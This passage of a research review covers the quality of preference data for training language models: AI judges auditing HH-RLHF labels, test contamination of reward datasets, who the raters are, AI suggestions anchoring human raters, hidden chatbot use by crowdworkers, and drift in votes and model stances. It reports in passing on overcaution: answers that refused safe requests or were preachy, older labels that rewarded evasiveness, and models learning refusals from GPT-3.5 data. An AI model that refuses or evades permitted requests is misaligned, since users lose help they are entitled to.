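The judge found a contradiction in 41% of these comparisons and marked 3,873 labels as flawed. It rejected the flagged pair's label in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% when the team chose pairs at random. If the random rate held across the training set, the judge would reject about 24,000 labels, so the audit would have found only a fraction of them.

Some of the mistakes are hard to dispute. In one example from the test set, a user who has been drinking says they think they are fine to drive. One answer suggests trying to drive as a test, and the other suggests taking the bus or calling an Uber. The human labeller chose the test drive. Other rejected labels were given to answers that contain invented facts or break off mid-sentence.

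Other categories are closer to matters of opinion, such as answers that the judge found preachy or condescending, that asked needless questions, or that refused a safe request. Raters often disagree about refusals, and AI judges tend to favour compliance. Standards have also changed. Anthropic's researchers suspected that its older labels rewarded evasiveness. If they did, a label that now looks wrong may have been a fair reading of the instructions at the time.

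Song and colleagues told the judge to flag only objectively incorrect labels and leave close calls alone, so that it would not overrule mere opinions. But judges disagree about which labels are objectively incorrect. On 450 flagged pairs from the test set, Gemini marked 191 labels as wrong. When the team added Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, at least two of the three judges rejected 118 labels, and all three rejected only 38.

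Any two of the judges gave the same verdict on 60 to 68% of pairs. Independent verdicts would have matched on 53 to 57%, given how often each judge reported a contradiction, so the judges agreed only moderately more than chance. The 38 unanimous cases are much safer to correct than the rest, though the judges could share a bias. The 3,873 corrections to the training set rely on Gemini alone, and no human relabelled any.

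The team offers further evidence that the rejected labels are harmful. After they trained a model with DPO on the whole dataset, it favoured the human-chosen answer in 71% of a clean sample but in only 41% of the pairs with rejected labels. The model should tend to disagree with those labels whether they are mistakes that contradict the rest of the data or sincere minority views.

The search method has the same limitation. It flags a label largely because similar pairs were labeled the opposite way, so it would also tend to flag labels from a rater who consistently disagreed with most others. To preserve rare topics, the team exempted from deletion about 2,400 pairs whose prompts resembled few others, but this doesn't protect rare opinions on common topics.

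Collecting a few new human labels for each rejected pair would help distinguish errors from dissent. Almost no new annotators should repeat an obvious error, but about one in five should repeat a label that reflects a view held by 20% of people. HH-RLHF can't provide this evidence because it normally has only one label per pair.

Cleaning also brought little measurable benefit. A model trained on the original data chose the human-preferred answer in 68.5% of test pairs. Deleting the rejected labels raised this to 68.8%, and reversing them where possible raised it to 69.0%, although a second run with reversed labels reached only 68.6%. The model had scored 68.5% before any training on HH-RLHF, so this test is a weak measure of what the data contribute.

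The gains looked larger on 142 test pairs whose labels the judge had reversed, and they appeared in all five repeated runs of a shorter experiment. But because the judge chose those labels, the result partly shows that training on a judge's corrections makes a model agree with that judge. There is a strong case for fixing dangerous or nonsensical labels and a much weaker one for deleting every label a judge disagrees with, since that may remove real preferences for a gain of half a point or less.

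### Test questions in the training data

Curated datasets can also overlap with the tests used to evaluate models trained on them. In 2024, the RewardBench team told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in the first Skywork dataset might match prompts in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. The team suspected that the Llama model that wrote the Skywork prompts had been trained on the test questions and reproduced them.

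The researchers checked several datasets for long runs of words in common with RewardBench:

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching prompts in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar, another public preference dataset | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 460 | 445 |

Average scores rose after the test questions were removed from the training data, from 92.5% to 93.1% for the 8B reward model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the 27B one. Normally, a model that has seen the test questions should do worse once they are removed. Both models improved on safety and reasoning, but the 8B model got worse on ordinary chat and the 27B model got worse on difficult chat questions.

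One explanation is that the datasets contained the same questions but often had different labels for which answer was better. A reward model is tested on which answer it prefers, so seeing a question in training helps only if the training label matches the test's. ArmoRM had labelled the overlapping pairs, and Liu and colleagues suspect that many of its labels differed from RewardBench's, though they did not check the individual pairs. The gains are also small, so some could be due to chance or to the validation set they used to decide when to stop the new runs.

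Sharing questions with the training data makes a benchmark less independent, even if it doesn't raise scores on it. For the 2025 dataset, the Skywork team removed any pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a test prompt, and a stricter search afterwards found no real overlap.

### Who gives the human labels

Filtering can only select from the judgments of the people a project has asked. HH-RLHF came from crowdworkers in the United States who wrote and rated conversations in English. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, a 2025 successor to HelpSteer2, used paid annotators in many countries, included several languages, and collected several judgments on each pair.

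PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, links people's ratings of language models to their backgrounds and views. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included samples meant to resemble the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant filled in a survey, then talked with some of 21 models and scored their answers. The models' ranking changed depending on which participants the researchers counted. Participants also chose their own topics, so two groups could rank the models differently because they had asked about different things.

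Raters' preferences can differ even when everyone answers the same question. In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), Lerner, Dorner and colleagues asked people how a moderator should treat two comments that mention different social groups. The answers varied with the raters' race, age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity. Models trained on different groups' answers also differed, so the choice of raters affected the models as well as the labels.

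Visitors to compar:IA, a public website run by the French government, put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. By early 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, mostly on conversations in French. This fills a gap, since most public preference data are in English. But the voters choose to take part and need no account, so they are not a representative sample of the French public, and a frequent visitor can be counted many times.

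| Dataset | How it found raters | Where they were | Language | People labelling each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | United States | English | Usually one |
| HelpSteer3 | Paid annotators | Many countries | English and several others | Several |
| PRISM | Paid participants, some in representative samples | 75 countries | English | Usually one |
| compar:IA | Volunteers on a public website | Mainly the French-speaking public | Mostly French | Usually one |

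PRISM covers many countries, but its participants wrote their own prompts, so it gives little evidence of how two people would judge the same answers. Collecting several verdicts per pair provides that evidence, but the verdicts reveal little about group differences unless the dataset also records who gave them. Community Alignment includes several verdicts per pair and records who gave them for part of its data.

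### Varied raters, merged labels

Asking a varied pool of raters can change which answer wins, but it does not by itself preserve the differences between raters. Suppose 70% of one group prefers a short answer and 80% of another prefers a long one. If a developer asks only the first group, the short answer wins 70% of votes. If the developer asks equal numbers from both groups and merges their labels, the short answer gets (70% + 20%)/2, or 45%.

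The merged figure matches neither group's preferences, and tuning exaggerates it. At β = 0.1, a policy that initially wrote both answers equally often would write the long one 88% of the time. The first group would get its preferred answer only 12% of the time despite supplying half the labels, so the developer would still have a narrow policy after paying for a broader sample.

Recruiting both groups was still worthwhile, because a policy based only on the first would have served the second even worse. But to keep what the broader sample revealed, the developer has to record who gave each label and use that information in training. Lerner and colleagues found some support for this in content moderation, where giving equal weight to separate classifiers for different groups worked better across combinations of those groups than training one classifier on all the labels together. The result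 may not carry over to chatbot answers.

### What companies disclose

Public datasets come with much more information about these choices than leading commercial models do. The developers of those models generally don't disclose the balance of human and AI labels, who their raters are, how many people judge each pair, or which pairs they discard.

Even fairly open projects omit some details. The 2025 Skywork paper gives the approximate number of annotators, their weekly output and a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per labelled pair, but its description of the annotators doesn't mention their nationalities or backgrounds. For most commercial models, outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing preference was rare among the raters, removed during curation or never sought.

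## Human raters who work with AI suggestions

A model may influence a human rater's label through a suggested label, a critique of the candidates, or a chatbot that the rater consults without telling anyone. Any of these can create a feedback loop, according to the swap test.

Raters can accept a suggested label as their verdict, whereas a critique or a set of search results leaves the verdict to them but affects what they notice. When raters secretly consult a chatbot, they may copy its verdict, and the developer doesn't know which labels the chatbot affected or which model the raters used.

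### Suggested labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of how far people follow suggested labels. In this pre-registered experiment, 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations. They read quotes from community discussions and marked which themes from a fixed list applied to each. The main set was 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels.

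Five people annotated each quote in every condition. A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, as a list marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted in the answer form. The team repeated the plain-list version with labels from Llama 3.1 70B and ran a smaller comparison, with its own control group, on 200 quotes from Boston.

Annotators took longer when they saw suggestions. They averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 66 with highlighted labels and about 78 with either list, though they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers, but they did no better on questions testing their understanding of the task.

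The suggestions had a much larger effect on the labels. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose:

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling the annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions also changed the mix of labels. Annotators applied "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes without suggestions and to 19 with the plain list of suggestions. A researcher using the assisted labels would have reached a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

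Some of this shift may have been an improvement, because people overlook labels when they have 20 to consider. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled speakers' attributes in several languages, a model caught some labels that the annotators had missed. But a preference pair has only two options, so a rater is unlikely to overlook one. Schroeder and colleagues did not test preference pairs, and people may be less willing to change a preference than a reading of someone else's words.

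### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

Assisted labels also make the model that suggested them look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which counts both missed and wrongly added labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. Its average score was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Only the human labels differed between the two comparisons.

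Suppose a judge labels 100 preference pairs, and raters working alone agree with it on 60. If the raters see its labels first and switch to its label on half of the other 40, they agree with it on 80. The judge's accuracy, measured against the raters' labels, rises from 60% to 80% even though its own labels haven't changed.

The same labels can make a better judge score lower than a worse one. Suppose a rival judge agrees with the unassisted raters on 65 pairs, including 30 of the 40 on which the first judge disagreed with them. If the raters accept the first judge's choice on half of those 30 pairs and on half of the other 10, where the rival sided with the first judge, the rival loses 15 matches and gains 5, so its score falls to 55. The first judge would now score much higher, and a developer would choose it.

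Assisted labels can also undermine attempts to correct a judge. In the earlier example of Xia and colleagues' correction, a length-biased judge preferred the short answer 45% of the time and people preferred it 60% of the time. If the people in the human sample had seen the judge's labels and adopted them in half of the cases where they disagreed, they would have chosen the short answer only 52.5% of the time. The correction would then remove only half of the bias, and the other half would appear to be human preference.

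The extra agreement between annotators is misleading too. Developers often treat agreement as a sign of reliable labels, but five people who see the same suggestion can agree because of it. The rise in full agreement from 8% to as much as 38% could therefore hide disagreement that a preference dataset should record.

### Critiques that help people find errors

The argument for assisting raters is that they miss many flaws on their own. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when a model suggested critiques. They also found 50% more of the flaws that writers had planted. This second result is good evidence that the critiques helped people find real problems and did not just lead them to report more flaws.

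*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI applied the idea to its own training data with CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded what each bug was. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used those ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters who didn't know who had written the critiques preferred CriticGPT's to a human's 63% of the time.

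CriticGPT also reported imaginary bugs and trivial faults much more often than people did, and longer critiques contained more real problems as well as more false ones. Contractors who started from its draft often deleted comments but less often added their own. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone and had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's. But they were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so the contractors mainly helped by catching its mistakes.

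The team also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critique did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. It also doesn't distinguish flaws the raters verified from flaws they took on trust.

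CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could remove some human biases from the labels while introducing new, consistent ones. They did not train a policy on the assisted labels to see whether it improved.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's output help people and which mislead them. Raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater that searched the web was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unassisted people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy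 to 89.3%.

The team then gave people different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. When the AI's verdict was right, showing its search results and quoted evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When its verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, not a significant difference. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 84–86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

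With evidence-assisted raters, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the same system reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help. By then the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate overall. Help that suits new raters may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

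### Checkable facts and matters of taste

A simple formula shows why the same assistance can improve some labels and damage others. Suppose a rater working alone is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability q, and the rater adopts the AI's verdict on a share s of the items, whether or not it is right. The rater's accuracy becomes

(1 − s) × h + s × q

Adopting verdicts raises accuracy only if q is greater than h. With DeepMind's overall figures and s = 0.5, accuracy would rise from 80.6% to about 84%. On the uncertain sentences, adopting verdicts at the same rate would lower it from 71.3% to about 66%. Showing raters evidence can raise accuracy above what this formula predicts, because they can check the evidence and reject a wrong verdict.

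On a matter of taste, the rater's settled preference is the right answer. Jain and colleagues likewise describe human preferences as an area where people are by definition more accurate than AI. The rater's accuracy, h in the formula, is then 1, so adopting the AI's verdicts can only reduce accuracy. If the AI correctly predicts a rater's preference 70% of the time and the rater adopts half of its verdicts, 15% of the labels no longer reflect the rater's preference.

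Some raters have no settled preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues' examples of inconsistent scores suggest. These raters have no real view for a suggestion to replace, but it can still do harm by turning random noise into bias. Ten undecided raters choosing at random would tend to split about evenly, but they may all vote the same way if they see the same suggestion.

Most preference judgments mix facts and taste. Suppose candidate B gives the landlord's deadline for returning the deposit as 14 days, and a critique links to a law that sets it at 30. A rater can check this and has a good reason to change their vote. If the critique is instead that candidate A "lacks empathy", the rater has nothing to check, and one who likes brief answers may start marking them down. Even accurate fact-checks can influence taste indirectly. Long answers usually contain more claims, so a critic that looks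 only for errors may find more in long answers and push raters towards short ones.

### Raters who consult AI without saying so

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (June 2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that language models had helped write 33 to 46% of the summaries in a task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that offers small paid jobs. They paid 44 workers to summarise medical abstracts and received 46 distinct summaries. They ran these through a classifier they had trained on ChatGPT's summaries and on human summaries from an earlier study. The classifier gave 21 summaries a probability above 50% of being synthetic, and 15 of those a probability of at least 98%. Keystroke records gave some support to these results, because the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had written without pasting.

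The sample was small, so even the lower estimate of 33% has a plausible range of 20% to 45%. The task also made AI use unusually tempting, because writing a summary is slow and a chatbot can do it quickly. A rater choosing between two answers has less to gain from a chatbot, because the choice takes one click, although reading two long answers carefully is also work. But if a rater copies a chatbot's choice, the copying is harder to detect, because the label is just "A" or "B" and has no writing style to examine.

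Later evidence covers more people but still provides little information about preference labels. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use at least once, but this is not the share of answers affected. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, said they used language models for open-ended questions.

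*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) is much more reassuring. The researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, then matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of 712,930 submissions. They found that AI-assisted submissions were rare, came mostly from a small number of workers and were routinely approved. The histories are better evidence than a classifier's predictions, but they don't cover other chatbots, and people who hide their AI use may be less willing to share their histories.

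Chatbot use that is rare across a large site can still matter in a small project. If 20 people label equal shares of a dataset and one of them copies every label from a chatbot, 5% of the labels come from that chatbot. Skywork-Reward-V2 had fewer than 20 annotators and openly allowed them to consult language models.

The most direct evidence about commercial preference data is anecdotal. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the work included rating ChatGPT's answers, and one contractor said colleagues used AI "all the time". Mercor, a company that supplies some of the raters, said it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches. These accounts show that some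 contractors use AI despite a ban, but not how often.

### Safeguards

Bans and obstacles reduce crowd workers' AI use but don't end it. In a second 2023 study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky and colleagues tested both on 720 Prolific workers. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and showed the source text as an image, which made it harder to copy. Workers' own reports were unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 whose behaviour gave the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

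Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check that needs no written text. The developer has a model label the same pairs, then checks whether each rater agrees with other raters beyond what the model's labels explain. Among the pairs on which the model chose A, a rater's score is how often their label matches another rater's label on the same pair, minus how often it matches another rater's label on a different pair. Suppose other raters chose A on 70% of these pairs. A rater who copies the model always chooses A, so they match another rater 70% of the time in both cases and score zero. An honest rater who also chose A 70% of the time might match 75% of the time on the same pair but only 58% on different pairs, for a score of 17 points.

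The team tested this on 10,461 preference pairs by replacing some raters' labels with GPT-4's and others with random or lazy answers. On average, a genuine rater scored higher than a simulated cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65 to 70% for four other methods. The check works less well if cheaters use a different model from the developer's. It could also penalise an honest rater with unusual tastes, who may agree with other raters as little as a copier does.

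Developers who want raters to see AI suggestions can record each rater's own judgment first. *WhoSaidIt* used this procedure to limit anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which having people make an initial decision reduced their overreliance on AI. Developers who keep both the original and revised labels can use the revised one for factual errors and the original one for taste. The original label may still become less independent over time if raters learn to anticipate the AI's usual preferences.

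A cheaper option is to hide the AI suggestion from raters on a random tenth of the pairs. With 10,000 pairs, the 1,000 unassisted labels would show how often people choose each kind of answer on their own, to within about 3 percentage points. Researchers could also use these labels to evaluate the model that made the suggestions.

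## Measured drift in preference data

Preference labels from different years can disagree even if no rater saw an AI suggestion and no filter removed anything. Suppose raters chose the short answer to the landlord question in 60% of comparisons last year and 50% this year. This is drift, a change over time in what preference data record. We can't tell from the two percentages whether people came to like more detail, the long answers improved, or something else changed.

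### Five sources of drift

Drift can come from the prompts, the candidates, the pool of raters, the standard each rater applies, or the rule that turns a verdict into a label. With AI feedback, the judge takes the place of the rule, so a new version of the judge can cause drift too. To isolate one source, a researcher has to hold the other four fixed:

| Source | Example | Comparison that isolates it |
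|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Users start asking about harder legal cases | The same raters judge the same models on old and new prompts in the same week |
| Candidates | The policy now writes eight steps instead of three | The same raters judge old and new answers to the same prompts in the same week |
| Pool of raters | More lawyers join | Old and new raters judge the same saved pairs in the same week |
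| Each rater's standard | A rater comes to expect links to the law | The same rater judges the same saved pairs months apart |
| Labelling rule or judge version | New instructions penalise long answers | Both versions label the same saved pairs |

A change in who is in the pool of evaluators can look like a change in their preferences. If tenants choose the short answer 70% of the time and lawyers choose it 30% of the time, it gets 60% of the votes when lawyers make up a quarter of the pool and tenants the rest. It gets 50% when lawyers make up half, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

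A change of judge version is the easiest source of drift to test, provided the developer has kept the old version, because the old and new versions can label the same pairs on the same day. Drift in human raters is harder to test because a person can't judge a pair as they would have a year ago.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

The public voting site Chatbot Arena has a long record of votes on models that stayed the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors to the site write a prompt, read answers from two models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They learn the models' names only after voting.

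The team kept only pairs in which both models had a fixed version, either a dated release such as gpt-4-0314 or a model with published weights. They left out names that a company can redirect to a newer model. They then fitted

chance of a "both are bad" vote = baseline for that pair of models + β × months since May 2023

Because every pair has its own baseline, β reflects only how votes on the same two models changed. The estimate is 1.71 percentage points a month, and the average "both are bad" share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The "both are bad" share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

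The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. Of the votes, 92% date from 2024, and the typical vote concerned a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months. The long-term trend therefore combines many short, overlapping records. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

Choices between the two answers were much steadier. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers, while the share of ties hardly changed. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often in August as in January. The 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of the same size. Over the same months, "both are bad" gained roughly 14 points as a share of all votes. The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023, when it fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level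 and then partly recovered. Few people voted in those months, so the evidence for stable comparisons is weak for 2023, though it is good for 2024.

Harder prompts could also produce more "both are bad" votes. Controlling for language, type of task, difficulty and length lowered the monthly rise only to 1.57 points, and on easy English prompts the rise was 1.30 points. But the public log contains no text, so the team could not compare votes on identical prompts. On prompts that the log marks as frequently repeated, the estimated rise was 1.61 points, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

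Even a model with a fixed version may answer differently if the site changes its settings. To check for this, the team tracked answer length, and only 8 of the 40 models they checked counted as stable. Llama 3 70B's answers grew 5.9% longer each month although its weights never changed, so the site's settings or the prompts had probably changed in a way the controls missed. Among pairs of length-stable models, "both are bad" still rose by 1.16 points a month. That is about two thirds of the main estimate, though the two estimates cover different models and months.

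In the last week of data, around 7 August 2024, daily traffic grew by 29% and the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs jumped by almost 9 points. People's standards are unlikely to change that quickly, so something else probably affected the votes. Excluding that week, the overall rise was 1.56 points a month.

### Returning voters and newcomers

Individual voters became harsher over time, so the rise did not come only from harsher people joining the site. Among 24,508 voters whose logged votes span at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Among voters who judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points a month, although this estimate uses only 11,642 votes. Newcomers also became harsher, with a voter's first recorded vote 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they arrived.

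In this log, however, a "voter" is an identifier derived from a network address. Many students may share one university address, and different students may use it in 2024 than in 2023, so a change in who votes could look like one person becoming stricter. Someone who votes from home and later from a café also counts as a new voter the second time. Shared addresses could explain the entire rise only if most returning addresses had passed to different people within months. That seems unlikely, but the study can't fully separate changes in raters' standards from changes in who is rating.

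It also can't establish why standards would have risen. Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that people came to expect more as AI improved. The average strength of the site's models did rise, but so steadily that its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed over those months. Seeing a stronger model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, which counts against an immediate effect but not a gradual one. Voters may also have begun to read more closely and notice flaws they used to miss.

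### Absolute labels and pairwise ones

To give an absolute label, such as a thumbs-up or a score out of 5, a rater compares an answer with their own idea of what is good enough, whereas for a pairwise label they compare it with another answer. Chen and colleagues describe a voter who chooses the better of two answers unless it falls below a threshold, in which case the voter rejects both. Suppose the voter thinks answer A deserves a 6 and answer B a 4. With a threshold of 5, the voter chooses A. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter chooses "both are bad", despite still thinking A is better.

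A developer who mixes absolute labels from different years can mistake a change in standards for a difference in quality. If one answer got a thumbs-up in 2023 and another got a thumbs-down in 2024, pairing them as preferred and rejected may reflect only that people had become stricter. When one rater compares both answers in one sitting, their threshold for a thumbs-up doesn't affect which one they prefer.

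Curation can bring the problem back if a developer discards every comparison in which raters call the answers "both bad". In the fourteen pairs from Chatbot Arena, this rule would have kept 84.5% of comparisons in the early period and 76.7% in the later one. If the extra discarded comparisons came mostly from difficult prompts, the later dataset would contain fewer difficult prompts, even though raters' choices between answers hadn't changed.

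The site's overall figures show how drift can hide progress. The average model in August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against the average model of May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all models was 19.4% at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

Unchanged models can serve as a reference for removing drift. Chen and colleagues took 18 fixed models with many votes. For each model, they measured the monthly change in the rate of "both are bad" votes on pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that from the change in the model's own rate. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting worse, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average was 0.19. Similarly, if a model's rejection rate rises from 15% to 23% while the rate on unchanged pairs rises by 7 points, the correction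 leaves a rise of only 1 point to explain.

The correction removes the effect of anything all the pairs have in common, including harder prompts, so its success doesn't prove that standards caused the drift. A developer may also want to keep some of the change, because if users now need better answers than in 2023, the uncorrected rate better measures whether they are satisfied. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected rates.

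### Asking the same people again

Researchers who recruit their own participants know that the same people are answering each time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The main results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

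People departed from their own usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour. If someone departs from their usual choice at random 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

The 6 to 20% range combines repeats within a session with repeats days apart, so it mixes momentary noise with lasting change. If people's views had drifted, they should have contradicted themselves more often between sessions than within one. Keswani and colleagues also looked for lasting change by fitting a small statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checking how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12.

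For the least consistent group, predictions based on one session's choices also became less accurate further into the future in three of four tests. Many of the more consistent people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. A developer can't tell from the choices alone whether these people were tired, which would be a reason to trust their earlier choices, or had worked out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to trust the later ones.

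No AI wrote the options or advised the participants, so this instability arose without a feedback loop. Some change between two rounds of preference data is therefore expected even if models do not influence the raters.

### Variety in users' messages

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a feedback loop in what people write to chatbots. They worry that users treat a model's answer as independent evidence, although the model learned from people like them, and that developers then treat users' views as independent of the model. The same belief would count twice on each pass, and everyone would become more confident without learning anything new.

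In their mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 people share their estimates of an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂. The group locks in to a wrong value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. The formula probably makes lock-in look easier than it is, because the AI can give each person the same weight regardless of group size. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each member of a large group less weight.

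They tested the idea on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through another website. It covers about 838,000 conversations over a year. A language model extracted the concepts in them, and the team arranged these in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of variety uses only concepts related to morality, politics or religion:

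variety = 1 − log(average of tree size / branch size) / log(tree size)

Here the branch is the smallest one that contains two randomly chosen concepts, and size is the number of concepts. If the only branch the two concepts share is the whole tree, variety is 1. In a tree of a million concepts, variety is 0.5 if every pair's smallest shared branch holds 1,000 concepts, and 0 if all the chosen concepts are identical.

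The team then checked whether the trend in variety bent downwards when the website switched to a new version of a GPT model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that the switch had an effect. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches the team could test. On the other measures, the evidence for the last GPT-3.5 switch was mixed.

The longer trends were less consistent. Over the year, the main measure fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When each of the most active 1% of users was compared with themselves, all six versions of the measure showed lower variety after updates. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and the main one was not. Qiu and colleagues therefore claim only partial support for their hypothesis. They describe the evidence as early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops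 occurred.

A new model could also change users' messages even if it learned nothing from earlier users, because different answers lead to different follow-up questions. The study measured messages, not preference labels, so at most it shows drift in the prompts. Narrower prompts would limit what raters can compare, but they wouldn't show that raters' preferences had narrowed.

### When a model's stances change

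In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use "drift" to mean a change in the model's stances during training, which is a different sense of the word. At many points in training, they asked small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning had a large and early effect. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 3B on WildChat conversations, the neutral share of its answers about immigration rose by 38 points, nearly all within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of answers from an older OpenAI model, instead raised the supportive share by 15 points. Most WildChat answers on these topics were neutral, and 62% of a sample of the neutral ones were refusals. The team traces this to GPT-3.5, so even before preference training,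 a new model can learn an older model's tendency not to take sides.

They then tuned the models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and reported minimal or no further change, but some of their results show larger changes. On UltraFeedback, support for abortion rose by only 5 points with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, but support for action on climate change rose by 20 points. With SimPO, a method similar to DPO, support for climate action rose by 27 points.

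The changes were mostly small, probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take nearly the same stance and differ more in length, tone and style. To test this, the team created answer pairs for 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposed answer. Tuning Llama 3 3B on these pairs with DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were preferred, and raised opposition by 46 points when the labels were reversed. PPO still had little effect, probably because its penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

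Drift in people's values is hard to see in standard preference data because raters seldom had to choose between opposing stances. If public opinion on immigration changed over several years, for example, the labels would barely show it.

### Giving recent labels more weight

If preferences do change, a developer can make older labels count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this by multiplying each pair's DPO error by

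γ^(age of the label)

where γ is between 0 and 1 and the newest labels have age zero. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. If preferences haven't changed, this discards useful information. A weighted average over 100 steps with equal numbers of labels would be about as noisy as an ordinary average over 39.

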